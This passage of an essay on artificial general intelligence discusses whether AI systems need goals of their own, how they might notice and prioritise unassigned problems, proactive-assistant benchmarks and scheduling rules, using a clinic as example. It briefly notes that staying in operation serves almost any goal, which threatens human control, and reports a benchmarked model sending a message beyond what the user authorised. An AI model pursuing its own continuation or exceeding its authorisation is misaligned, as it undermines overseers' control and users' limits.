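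Roli and colleagues could object that the throw was already implicit in the simulator's physics, much as they say the digital organisms that evolve in the simulation Avida can exploit only what its set-up already allowed. But that objection would also disqualify the human discovery that an engine block can crack a coconut, since this use is implicit in the physics of metal and shell. A stronger objection is that the underlying model had learned from human writing, which contains plenty about jumping and throwing. The experiment shows that an algorithm can find a use its designers did not foresee, but not that these agents can improvise as broadly as people.

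### Large worlds and small ones

Jaeger's later version of the argument is more cautious. He considers AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current framework of AI research because algorithms differ from organisms in three ways. Organisms manufacture themselves, whereas people write algorithms and supply their targets. A cell's genetic code is inseparable from its body, because the cell needs enzymes to read its genes and needs its genes to make the enzymes. Computer engineers, however, keep software and hardware apart so that one machine can run many programs. Finally, an organism lives in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world, where information is scarce or misleading and most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm's small world consists of data in a fixed format and problems that are already well defined.

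Defenders' best reply to the point about lists uses the idea of a large world. A system may have learned thousands of general facts about hardness, weight and breaking, but it still has to decide which of them matter now. This leads to a regress, because the system must know what is relevant before it can limit its search, and finding that out takes another search. Jaeger thinks organisms escape the regress because they have needs. Sugar, for example, is relevant to a bacterium because the bacterium has to eat. An algorithm has no needs, so in Jaeger's view nothing is relevant to it.

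A purpose given by someone else provides a standard of relevance, just as needs do. The instruction "Keep the clinic running well" makes the refrigerator's temperature relevant and the colour of its door irrelevant, even if the system applies this standard badly. Jaeger also says that a bacterium tells food from toxins through evolved mechanisms, so he doesn't think it reasons its way out of the regress. If evolution can produce a working sense of relevance, training might produce one too, and defenders need to explain why it could not. Being alive is a weak explanation, since bacteria are alive but lack general intelligence.

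### Where human goals come from

People did not choose their basic drives either. Evolution gave them hunger, fear and attachment to their children, and parents and teachers shaped many of their other goals. If a goal that comes from outside cannot be one's own, people have few goals of their own, yet they are the standard example of general intelligence.

The best answer for defenders is to distinguish the origin of a drive from what sustains it now. Evolution is not an agent and had no purpose in producing hunger. Jaeger writes that an organism's first goal is to stay alive, and that nobody told it to. The organism pursues this goal through the same activity that keeps it in existence, and it dies if that activity stops. People can store an algorithm, erase it and load it again without affecting its performance. So the organism, unlike the algorithm, has something at stake, however each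 came about.

This is a real difference, and it explains why food matters to a bacterium, but not why solving many kinds of problems should require such stakes. Upbringing is also harder for defenders to deal with than evolution, because parents and teachers are agents with purposes for the child. Defenders could say that an adult's goals are their own because the adult can question and revise what others taught. The test would then be whether a system can revise its aims, which is close to Yamada's strong autonomy and does not require a metabolism.

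Others accept the need for self-direction without tying it to biology. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, argues that felt states such as hunger and pleasure support self-direction in people by connecting thoughts to things in the world and giving a person control over the processes that lead to action. Kyambadde holds that engineers can reproduce both functions in a computational model. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* emphasizes full autonomy but assigns desires and inner motivation to "Strong AI", a separate category of machines with real mental states.

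Roli and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to their argument. If nobody could distinguish true agency from an algorithm that mimics it, the argument would have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more because it also covers how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a good reason for biologists to use the account, but it does not identify any task at which the mimic would fail. If an AGI is a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, a perfect mimic would count as an AGI.

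### How machines produce goals

Machines already produce goals without biological needs. The simplest way is to derive instrumental goals from a final goal, which the system pursues for its own sake. A planner can work backwards from the final goal by finding an action that would achieve it and making each of that action's unmet requirements a new goal. It repeats this for each new goal until it reaches requirements that are already met.

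To run well, the clinic needs usable vaccines, which must be kept in a cold refrigerator. If the refrigerator's compressor has failed, an engineer must visit to repair it. The system can work out these steps from the manager's original instruction, even though the manager never mentioned a compressor or an engineer. Some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, serve almost any final goal, which creates problems for human control.

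Other systems invent goals that serve no outside task. Psychologists use the term "intrinsic motivation" for the drive to explore or practise for its own sake, and AI researchers have borrowed it for internal signals that reward a system for doing so. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of signal in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Knowledge-based signals compare what happens with what the system expected, and may reward it for surprise, novelty or better predictions. Competence-based signals reward it for achieving goals it has generated itself. Colas and colleagues call systems that use competence-based signals "autotelic", from the Greek words for "self" and "end".

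Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as the coordinates a block should reach or the sentence "find a red object", and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. In standard reinforcement learning with several goals, engineers provide both. An autotelic agent must produce its own goal descriptions and judge its own success.

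*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes how such an agent trains. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a goal from a probability distribution over possible goals. It acts according to a policy, a rule that selects each action based on the current situation and the chosen goal. Its own reward function scores the result, and the agent uses the score to improve the policy. Over many episodes, the agent can move from easier goals to harder ones, which *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022) calls a self-curriculum.

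Suppose a robot arm is practising with blocks, and its designers have programmed it to favour the goals on which it is improving fastest. It pushes a block successfully 98% of the time and is no longer improving. Its success rate at stacking two blocks has risen from 40% to 60%, while its success rate at stacking ten remains at zero, so it will practise stacking two. Once it has mastered that, it may start making progress with three. The robot chooses between these exercises without anyone assigning them, and it does not need to want anything in Jaeger's sense to do so.

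Some researchers see this kind of learning as a route to AGI. *HERAKLES* (2025) reports the view that agents must be autotelic to keep learning increasingly complex tasks throughout their lives. An autotelic agent need not have ultimate goals of its own, though. The robot chooses its exercises, but its designers decided that improvement was worth pursuing and built the rule that rewards it. Cloos and colleagues observe that in this research an engineered signal or generator still defines what counts as progress.

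Language models can invent goals in ordinary words. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes open-ended agents that set their own immediate goals, but always within the limits of their design or of a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Those instructions may be as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment", but they still come from a person.

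Agents without an assigned task come closer to having goals of their own. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), they settled into one of three patterns: building projects, studying themselves methodically or developing philosophical ideas. On the island that Cloos and colleagues built, agents bowled with a rock, spelled out a name in cubes and drew pictures with blocks, even though the island reset every hour. One agent celebrated a record of fifty juggling cycles, then realised that its catches were not genuine, so it cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

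No person gave that agent the goal of juggling, and the goal does not appear to have served any further task. But people had written a file describing the agents as curious and easily bored, and software prompted each agent to continue whenever it stopped. Juggling could therefore be a way of following an instruction to be curious. The experiment cannot settle whether the agents had final aims of their own, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. The experiment does show that a system can set itself detailed goals, judge whether it has met them and change its standards without any of the biological organisation that Roli and colleagues consider necessary.

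### Problems that people still formulate

Roitblat (2025) has since made a case for self-direction that doesn't depend on the system wanting anything. In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, he argues that AI models carry an "anthropogenic debt", meaning that people have done most of the work that the models get credit for. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the measures of progress, the prompt and the choice of problems to solve. He credits the machine with only one contribution, adjusting its own parameters. He compares this to a runner who drives almost the whole length of a marathon and walks across the finish line.

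This complaint rests on a distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem, such as winning at chess, has a known starting point, a fixed set of moves and a clear test of success. Climate change has none of these, and much of the difficulty is deciding how to frame it. For example, people have to decide whether to protect Venice by raising the city or by building barriers at the entrance to its lagoon.

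Even a well-defined puzzle can be easier or harder to solve depending on how it is framed. Take a 64-square checkerboard and remove two opposite corners, both red. Can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, if each domino covers two neighbouring squares? Each domino must cover one red square and one black, and the board now has 30 red squares and 32 black, so no arrangement can work. Framing the puzzle this way saves a computer from having to try every arrangement, and the same idea works on larger boards. Roitblat thinks a general intelligence must be able to find such framings for itself, and that current models can only reproduce ones that people have already found.

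Roitblat's prediction about new problems looks doubtful in 2026. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, if correct, would be an answer that no person had written down for a model to copy. However, mathematicians had formulated that problem long before, so the example doesn't address the part of his complaint about selecting problems.

His list also mixes different kinds of contributions. The number of layers in a network is like the anatomy of a brain, and no person designed their own brain. Training data is like an education, which people also receive from others. The contributions that matter for the autonomy requirement are selecting problems, representing them and deciding what would count as a solution. But a system could do all of this and still serve a purpose that someone else gave it.

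### Own ends or a broad mandate

An example in *The Start Button Problem* illustrates how a system's ability can be separate from the source of its goals. A person presses a button to start an automated car factory. The robots find that a part is missing, so they make a substitute from other parts and finish a car that differs from the original design. *The Start Button Problem* concludes that the robots did not decide to adapt, because they were only executing a program that allowed for adaptation. Whether or not the robots decided, in the example they improvised a repair, which Roli and colleagues say algorithms cannot do. The repair is not less inventive because a person started the process.

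Roli and colleagues start from the premise that any general system would have to choose a suitable measure of success, pick out worthwhile tasks from many irrelevant ones, and define what is worthwhile. A broad mandate leaves most of this to the system. At the clinic, it would have to find the tasks, choose whether to judge success by waiting times, wasted vaccines or patient complaints, and decide whether harmony among the staff is worthwhile.

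There is a good case that an AGI needs these demanding abilities. The argument that it also needs goals of its own requires the further claim that only a being with its own needs could have these abilities. But a temporary manager who runs the clinic according to its owner's wishes uses the same abilities. She knows to deal with the refrigerator before the booking software because she knows about clinics and understands the owner's purpose, not because she has needs of her own, such as food and a salary.

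The arguments therefore support a broad mandate at most. Roli and colleagues allow that new kinds of machine, such as robots made from living cells, might escape the limits they describe, but warn that an AGI able to choose its own goals would by definition not be aligned with human interests. "By definition" is too strong, since a system might freely choose goals that suit people. But nobody could count on that, and developers have no need to take the risk if a purpose given by people is enough for general intelligence.

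## Noticing problems nobody has pointed out

A system with a broad mandate has a purpose but no list of tasks, so it has to work out for itself what is wrong. A problem is a gap between how things are and how, by some standard, they should be. For example, the vaccines in a clinic's refrigerator should stay between 2 and 8 °C, but one morning the thermometer reads 9 °C. To detect this problem, the system needs a model of the world that connects the reading to a refrigerator with vaccines in it, and a standard, here the permitted range, by which 9 °C is too warm.

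The gap may not have opened yet. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of AI assistants that act without a request, and sorts the needs such an assistant might notice into four types. A dependency is a missing prerequisite for a future activity, such as consent forms that nobody has printed for Thursday's vaccinations. A blockage stops something already under way, as the broken booking software does. A risk is a bad outcome that has not happened yet, such as the loss of the vaccines. An opportunity is a benefit that can be missed without causing a failure, such as a supplier's discount that ends on Friday. Opportunities fit the definition only if the standard includes improving on the present, which is one reason people disagree about how many of them an assistant should mention.

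### Unusual, wrong, or already stated

Anomaly detection, a long-established technique, finds readings that depart from the usual pattern. It requires a record of the past but no standard for what should happen. If the clinic's refrigerator had run at 9 °C every day for a year, a detector trained on the clinic's records from that year would not flag the temperature, even as the vaccines spoiled. It would flag an empty waiting room on a public holiday, which is not a problem. Anomalies are still useful clues, because well-run places usually have a normal pattern that trouble tends to disturb.

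Problem finding also differs from solving a problem that somebody has stated. Roitblat illustrates this with E = mc². Anyone who passed high-school algebra can solve the equation, but Einstein had to think of mass and energy in a new way to formulate it. Roitblat's more modest example is the Bongard problem, a visual puzzle with two groups of six drawings. The solver has to identify a feature that all the drawings in one group share and all those in the other lack. In 2018 a programmer named Kharagorgiev simplified these puzzles so that a neural network only had to choose which of two images matched the first group. The network did passably well, but it no longer had to answer the open question of what distinguished the groups. Similarly, checking whether a refrigerator is between 2 and 8 °C is much easier than working out what needs attention in a clinic.

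### The art students

Psychologists began studying problem finding as a separate activity in the 1960s. In 1964, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi brought 31 art students, one at a time, into a studio with 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student arranged some of the objects on an empty table and had an hour to draw them. As Sawyer recounts in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, about half the students chose their objects quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour developing it. The others handled the objects, rearranged them, changed materials and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes.

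Art critics judged the second group's drawings more original and more aesthetically compelling. Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about exhibitions, dealers, sales and jobs. The students who had spent the longest finding a problem were far more successful as artists. Of the 11 who had spent the least time on this, eight had left art altogether.

The sample was small and came from one school, and the study could not show that exploring caused the later success. Students who were more committed to art may have both explored more and stayed in the profession longer. Sawyer, who was Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral student, regards the results as decisive, which seems too strong for 31 people. The study recorded what the students did, so it may have measured their inclination to explore rather than their ability. Some of those who started drawing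 at once might have explored just as well if a teacher had told them to.

The experiment does show how much problem finding can take place inside an assigned task. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi told every student to draw a still life and supplied all the objects, but they gave no standard for a good drawing. The students who explored had to work out what their drawing should achieve as well as how to achieve it. Most problems in a clinic require less of this because someone has already set the standard, such as the 2 to 8 °C range for vaccines.

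### From a thermometer reading to a goal

AI researchers had a design for noticing problems well before today's language models. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, describe an agent called ARTUE that could change its goals when events surprised it. They called the general scheme "goal-driven autonomy". Unlike an ordinary planning program, a goal-driven agent monitors whether events are going as it expected, and it can adopt a goal that was not in its original instructions. At the clinic, the scheme would work like this:

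1. **Predict.** The system plans for a nurse to give vaccinations at ten o'clock. It expects the refrigerator to stay at about 5 °C until then.
2. **Detect a discrepancy.** The thermometer reads 9 °C, which is 4 °C above the prediction.
3. **Explain it.** Somebody may have left the door open, the thermometer may be faulty, or the compressor may have failed. The door sensor shows that the door is closed, a second thermometer agrees with the first, and the temperature has risen steadily for three hours. The compressor is the likeliest cause.
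4. **Form a goal.** The system adopts the goal of getting the vaccines into a working refrigerator and finding out whether they are still usable.
5. **Manage the goals it holds.** The system was already trying to restore the booking software. It has to decide whether to pursue both goals, postpone one, or drop a goal that no longer makes sense, such as giving those vaccines at ten.

The explanation matters because the right goal depends on what caused the reading. If the second thermometer had read 5 °C, the system should have ordered a new thermometer and left the vaccines where they were. An agent that acted on the first reading without explaining it would sometimes move vaccines unnecessarily.

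The scheme can miss problems because its second step compares the world with a prediction rather than a standard. If the system has already accounted for the failed compressor and correctly predicts 9 °C, the reading will match the prediction even though the vaccines are too warm. Conversely, a reading of 3 °C would be unexpected but not a problem. Engineers therefore have to make the system compare each reading with the permitted range as well as with its prediction.

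Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation. They report that it performed well in a complex environment and that each component contributed to the result. But ARTUE formed its goals from rules its engineers had written. It could detect almost any unexpected event in the simulation, but could respond only with goals those rules covered. A similar system in a clinic would need rules for refrigerators and booking software, as well as a rule for colleagues whose messages have become curt, which would be much harder to write.

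### Language models and needs that nobody states

Language models have largely removed the need to write those rules, because they learn from text what refrigerators are for and what goes wrong with them. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether models use this knowledge without being asked. In the earliest of these tests, models offered too much help. For *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded people's computer activity during coding, writing and daily life, and turned the recordings into a benchmark called ProactiveBench. At each of the 233 events in its test set, a model either proposes a task or stays silent, and a second model, trained to imitate human judges, predicts whether the user would have accepted that choice.

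OpenAI's GPT-4o had a recall of 98%, meaning that it missed very few of the occasions when help was needed. Its precision was only 48%, so more than half of its proposals were unwanted. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 64.6%:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4815 × 0.9811 / (0.4815 + 0.9811) ≈ 0.646

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, offered help even when the user was only switching between programs. Training on thousands of simulated events raised the best F1 score to just 66.5%. Lu and colleagues found that the trained models still tended to offer as much help as they could.

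ProactiveBench mostly concerns what a user is doing at the moment. Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactivity*, looked at problems that emerge only when someone connects several documents. Each of the 1,000 cases in their benchmark, PROBE, contains about 80 emails, calendar entries and other documents belonging to an imaginary employee. A few together reveal one obstacle, such as a missed deadline, and the rest are distractions. The model has to find the relevant documents, identify the obstacle, choose the right action from about 25 options, and specify details such as whom to email.

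GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both leading models of 2025, scored 0.40 out of 1 on the final stage. Most of the difficulty was in identifying the obstacle. When models misidentified it, they got its root cause wrong in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, and they also often named the wrong person. After identifying the obstacle correctly, models rarely chose the wrong type of action, though they often left out important details.

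PROBE is easier than a real office in one respect. Every case contains exactly one obstacle that the model must report, so it never has to decide whether anything is wrong. The length of the material makes the task harder. Three human annotators averaged 0.71 for identifying the obstacle and 0.67 for choosing the action, but they worked from summaries about a hundredth as long as what the models read. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that length is the main challenge. These scores don't show how people would compare with models on the same material.

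Real workplaces usually have several problems at once, and an obvious one can hide the rest. *TIDE* (2026) adapted PROBE so that each workspace contained four to six problems. When GPT-5 mini listed everything it could find in one pass, it scored 48% for how fully it identified the hidden problems. Its score rose to 68% when it searched in rounds, looking each time for problems not yet on its list, and used templates drawn from solved cases. One template describes two conflicting copies of a report that both feed into an approaching review, and lists which signs to look for and in what order. Even with both methods, the best of the four models tested scored only 22% at identifying bugs in real software.

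Some tests start from a vague request, which makes them only partly relevant to noticing problems unprompted. In *π-Bench* (2026), a simulated user asks for something like a client presentation and leaves out preferences that the assistant could find in earlier sessions or ask about. The proactivity score is the share of these preferences that the assistant met unprompted or asked about before the user supplied them. GPT-5.4 did best, at 67%, but its score ranged from 46% when it worked for a researcher to 78% for a marketer. An assistant can complete the work and still score badly, because the simulated user eventually explains any preferences the assistant missed.

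### When to speak up

The newest tests also examine whether the assistant should have acted at all. Pei and colleagues created 400 scenarios in which an assistant has access to someone's email, calendar, chat, files and other records. Events arrive one by one, and after each one the assistant can look things up, remind the user, prepare something, act, or do nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They accepted 73% of the responses from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the ten, and 70% from Claude Opus 5.5.

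Acting too early or going too far accounted for 61% of the rejected responses. The two best models also held back most often, in about 30% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B almost never held back, so it never failed by staying silent when help was needed, but annotators accepted only 55% of its responses. In one scenario, the user's files authorised a message containing just the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected the message as excessive.

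Among responses that only reminded the user of something, annotators accepted 59% when the model had read the relevant files or records and 41% when it had not. The situations were invented, the annotators had similar backgrounds, and people differ in how much initiative they want. Even so, false alarms, a problem for GPT-4o in 2024, were clearly still common two years later.

None of this separates noticing from general skill, since a model might miss a problem because the whole task is too hard for it. To separate the two, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, first give each model the task alone, with all the facts, and then score its teamwork only on tasks it passed. One part of their benchmark measures initiative in situations where the team needs something that is nobody's job, such as help for a struggling colleague,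 and nobody asks the model to act.

| Model | Tasks solved alone, of 240 | Initiative score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 238 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 72% |
| Grok 4.7 | 220 | 23% |
| GLM-5.3 | 216 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 212 | 5% |

The first column covers the whole benchmark, and the second covers only its 30 initiative tasks. GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5 could solve most tasks when they had all the facts, but they almost never met a need that nobody had assigned. This is good evidence that solving problems and acting on unassigned ones are different skills. However, a model could score low because it failed to notice the need, or because it noticed and left the matter to others. The gap between Astra and these models shows that weak initiative is not a fixed limit of language models. Astra's 87% is a high score, but the tests used small, simulated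 teams and lasted only three to eight rounds of conversation, whereas a clinic runs for years.

### Working out the aim of a game

ARC-AGI-3 tests a related ability with games that come without instructions. The system has to try actions, observe what changes, build a model of how the game works, infer what counts as winning, and plan how to win. It starts without two parts of the definition of a problem, a model of the world and a standard, and has to discover both.

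When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, while people could solve every game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, or 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning. Such a large difference makes sense because a system that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out again what it had learned about the game. According to AGI Society, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

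These scores are strong evidence that models can pursue goals nobody has described to them, but weaker evidence that they can find problems. Each game has an aim that its designers chose, and a system can confirm its guess about that aim by advancing through the levels. A clinic offers no such confirmation when someone rescues the vaccines. It also contains many possible aims at once, and a system has to judge which of them deserve attention. The games also don't test whether a system would start looking for problems while doing other work.

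Time horizons measure something further from problem finding. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated this at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in 2025. By May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons.

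People assign each of those tasks with a description of what to do. A system doing a long task must still notice some problems along the way, such as a program that fails halfway through, but those problems matter because they block the assigned goal. A system could work on the clinic's accounts for a week without a mistake and never open the temperature log.

### Research questions

Finding problems is harder in research, because a good question may concern something that nobody yet regards as a gap. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared a language model's ideas with those of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. More than 100 researchers wrote ideas or reviewed them without knowing their source. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' but slightly less feasible.

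The result changed when people carried the ideas out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned the model's ideas and human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a short paper about it. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. A proposal can describe an interesting gap that doesn't exist or isn't worth closing, and reviewers find this hard to see before anyone has done the work.

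Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model, in one field and on topics the organisers had chosen, so they are weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do. Their design is still the right one for testing newer models, because carrying out the research tests whether there was a real problem, while judging a question by how it reads rewards a system for sounding original.

### Whose standards

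Roitblat's complaint that people do most of the problem-setting for AI models suggests a deeper objection. Perhaps a model never really finds a problem, because it only checks the world against standards that people supplied. The tests support part of this. In every one of them, somebody or something had decided what would count as a problem before the model began:

| Test | What the model has to find | Where the standard came from |
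|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Whether the user wants help, and with what | Human judges, imitated by a trained model |
| Pasternak and colleagues | One hidden obstacle | Cases written by GPT-4.1 to the researchers' design |
| *π-Bench* | Requirements the user left out | Tasks based on experts' own work |
| Pei and colleagues | Whether, when and how far to help | Annotators |
| Wu and colleagues | A need that is nobody's job | Researchers, using real records and existing tests |
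| ARC-AGI-3 | The aim of a game | The game's designers |

People get most of their standards from others too. The nurse who worries about a reading of 9 °C learned from someone else that vaccines should stay below 8 °C, a limit the manufacturer established. She still deserves credit for noticing the problem, because nobody told her to check that reading against the limit. For the same reason, relying on borrowed standards should not disqualify a model from being credited with finding problems.

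A better version of the objection is about how explicitly people must supply the standard. ARTUE needed a rule for each kind of goal. Language models can apply standards that nobody has written down for the case at hand, and Pei and colleagues found that the best of them did so acceptably almost three-quarters of the time. The templates in *TIDE* fall in between. They came from solved cases, but the model wrote them itself and then recognised new examples.

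People also sometimes reject the standard they were given, or invent one. The clinic might log its refrigerator's temperature once a day, as its rules require, and an experienced nurse might realise that the rule is inadequate because vaccines can spoil between readings. The art students who explored for 50 minutes did something similar when they decided what their drawings should achieve. There is little evidence that models do this. One of the island agents that Cloos and colleagues studied cancelled its own juggling record and set stricter rules, but the tests of proactive assistance give a model no credit for showing that the standard was wrong.

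Even the nurse judges the logging rule by a further standard that she did not invent, that patients should get vaccines that work. A system told to keep the clinic running well could reason from the same purpose to the same criticism without needing an aim of its own.

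## Deciding which problems matter most

Once the clinic's system has found three problems, it has to decide which to deal with first. To do this, it must estimate what will happen if each problem is left for later, such as how fast the vaccines will spoil, how many patients will fail to book, and whether one of the two colleagues is likely to resign. It must also weigh those outcomes against one another, for example by deciding how many lost bookings would be as bad as one spoiled tray of vaccine. Two managers who agree on every forecast may still disagree about what matters more, and events can't settle that disagreement in the same way that they can prove a forecast wrong.

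### Smith's rule

Scheduling theory, the branch of mathematics that studies the order in which to do jobs, has an exact answer to a simple version of this question. Suppose one worker has several jobs and does them one at a time. Job j takes p_j hours, and every hour before its completion costs w_j. If the worker completes job j at time C_j, then:

total cost = Σ w_j · C_j

The worker can minimize this total by following Smith's rule, which is to divide each job's cost per hour of delay by the hours it needs and do the jobs in descending order of the result. *WSRPT is 1.2259-competitive for Weighted Completion Time Scheduling* (Jamalabadi and Schwiegelshohn, 2023) calls this quotient, w_j / p_j, the Smith ratio and notes that the rule always gives the best order for a single machine.

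Here are some invented figures for the clinic, with costs in arbitrary units:

| Problem | Cost per hour of delay | Hours needed | Smith ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking software | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Refrigerator | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Staff dispute | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The rule puts the booking software first, then the refrigerator, then the dispute. The system restores the software after one hour, repairs the refrigerator after four and settles the dispute after twelve, so the total cost is 5 × 1 + 6 × 4 + 8 × 12 = 125. Starting with the problem that costs the most per hour would reverse the order and raise the total to 8 × 8 + 6 × 11 + 5 × 12 = 190.

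Swapping two neighbouring jobs shows why the rule works. If the system repaired the refrigerator before the software, the software would wait three more hours, adding 15 to the total loss, and the refrigerator would be ready one hour sooner, subtracting only 6. The dispute would wait no longer, since the other two jobs take four hours in either order. The same comparison applies to any neighbouring pair, so whenever a schedule departs from the order of the ratios, some swap will reduce the total loss.

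Suppose the manager rates the dispute at 48 an hour instead of 8. Its ratio becomes 6, and it goes first. The higher figure might be a new estimate, if the manager has heard that one of the two colleagues is about to resign, or a different weight, if the manager cares more about how the staff get on. The ratio is the same in both cases, but the system has to distinguish them because it can check a rumour about a resignation and can't check how much harmony is worth.

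Rough figures are often good enough. With these hours, the dispute stays last at any rating below 16 and goes first only above 40. How the system defines a job can matter more than how precisely it estimates the cost of delay. Repairing the refrigerator takes three hours, but moving the vaccines to another one might take fifteen minutes and remove the whole cost of delay. That job has a ratio of 24, so it should come first. A good manager would probably see this without calculating.

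### Where a machine gets its weights

"Keep the clinic running well" does not specify how bad a quarrel is compared with a warm refrigerator. The manager could supply the weights, though few people can put a figure on an hour of bad feeling, and comparing problems is easier. Given these hours, a manager who would settle the dispute before touching the booking software has implicitly rated it above 40. The system could also infer weights from past choices by people at the clinic.

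A system will weigh its aims against each other even if nobody tells it how. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about clinics and quarrels, and much of that writing reflects ordinary judgements about what is urgent. Its developers then train it further by rewarding some kinds of behaviour over others. It therefore arrives with priorities that nobody at the clinic chose, and the manager may not discover them until two aims conflict. A cautious system would ask the manager when it was unclear how much weight each aim should get, at least when the answer could change which problem came first.

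Anything missing from the list of downsides has, in effect, a weight of zero. If the list omits the loss of staff privacy, reading employees' personal messages will look like an efficient way to shorten the dispute. People who write instructions rarely mention such downsides because they expect a human manager to know them already.

### What the rule leaves out

Smith's rule assumes that every hour of delay to a job does the same harm. But vaccines may survive for three and a half hours and then be worthless. The order in the example repairs the refrigerator after four hours, which is too late to save them, but repairing it first would work. Deadlines also make the best order much harder to find. *Single-Machine Scheduling*, a guide to these problems, classes minimising total weighted tardiness as "strongly NP-hard", which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. A job's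 tardiness is how long after its deadline it finishes, or zero if it finishes on time. A system can compare all six possible orders of three jobs, but twenty jobs have more than two billion billion orders, so it has to accept a good order that may not be the best.

A system that is uncertain about a problem also has to decide how long to investigate it. Suppose the refrigerator is equally likely to need a fuse, which takes half an hour, or a compressor, which takes five and a half hours. The average is still three hours, and if the system can't break off a repair once it has begun, using the average gives the best expected result without further information. If the system knew the fuse had blown, the refrigerator's ratio would be 12, and repairing it before the software would save 3.5. If it knew the compressor had failed, the original order would still be right. Knowing the cause therefore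 saves 1.75 on average. All three problems wait while the system investigates, at a combined loss of 19 an hour, so the check is worth making only if it takes less than about five and a half minutes. Working this out takes time too, so a practical system needs some rules of thumb for when to stop deliberating.

New problems can also arrive while the system is busy. If it can interrupt its work, it can apply the rule to the hours remaining on each job. Jamalabadi and Schwiegelshohn report that this keeps the total completion time, weighted by importance, within about 1.23 times that of the best schedule made with full knowledge of future jobs. *Online Scheduling of a Single Machine to Minimize Total Weighted Completion Time* shows that without interruption, a modified rule guarantees a total at most twice the optimum, and that no rule without foresight can guarantee better. These results ignore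 the time lost in switching between jobs, which can be considerable for a person.

An AI system can also run several copies of itself. With identical machines working in parallel, Smith's rule is no longer always optimal, but its total weighted completion time is at most about 21% higher than the best schedule's. The system still needs priorities, because the clinic may have only one repair engineer and one manager to approve the bills.

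Finally, the rule assumes that every job is worth finishing. The two colleagues might make up by lunchtime, or they might resent a machine's attempt to mediate. A job can also take much longer than expected. If the system has spent eight hours on the dispute and expects to need eight more, the hours already spent should not count in favour of continuing. Goal-driven autonomy, the scheme for noticing discrepancies and forming goals, includes a step for dropping goals, but this step works only if the system recognises that a goal is no longer worth pursuing.

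### Keeping the larger goal

A schedule is useful only if the system keeps track of the schedule's purpose. In one demanding sense, autonomy means keeping larger goals across settings and leaving the current task when those goals require it. A person absorbed in a video game still gets up when the kitchen fills with smoke. Likewise, the clinic's system should be able to work on the booking software for hours without losing track of the software's purpose, which is to serve patients, and stop if something more serious happens to them.

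In 2022, language models had almost no autonomy. GPT-3 kept no memory from one request to the next, and developers had not trained it to pursue anything over weeks or months. It was unclear whether autonomy would need very different methods or only simple additions, but simple additions have since achieved a lot. Developers now give agents files for notes, tools for acting and software that prompts them to continue, and they train models on much longer tasks. A model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually still don't change while it works, so an agent that runs for weeks depends on its notes and on consulting them at the right moment.

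### Running a shop

For *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit, and it chose what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It kept notes on balances and expected cash flow because the shop's whole history was too long for it to process at once.

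In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop lost money. Some of the mistakes Anthropic reported were failures of estimation. Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold the cubes at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

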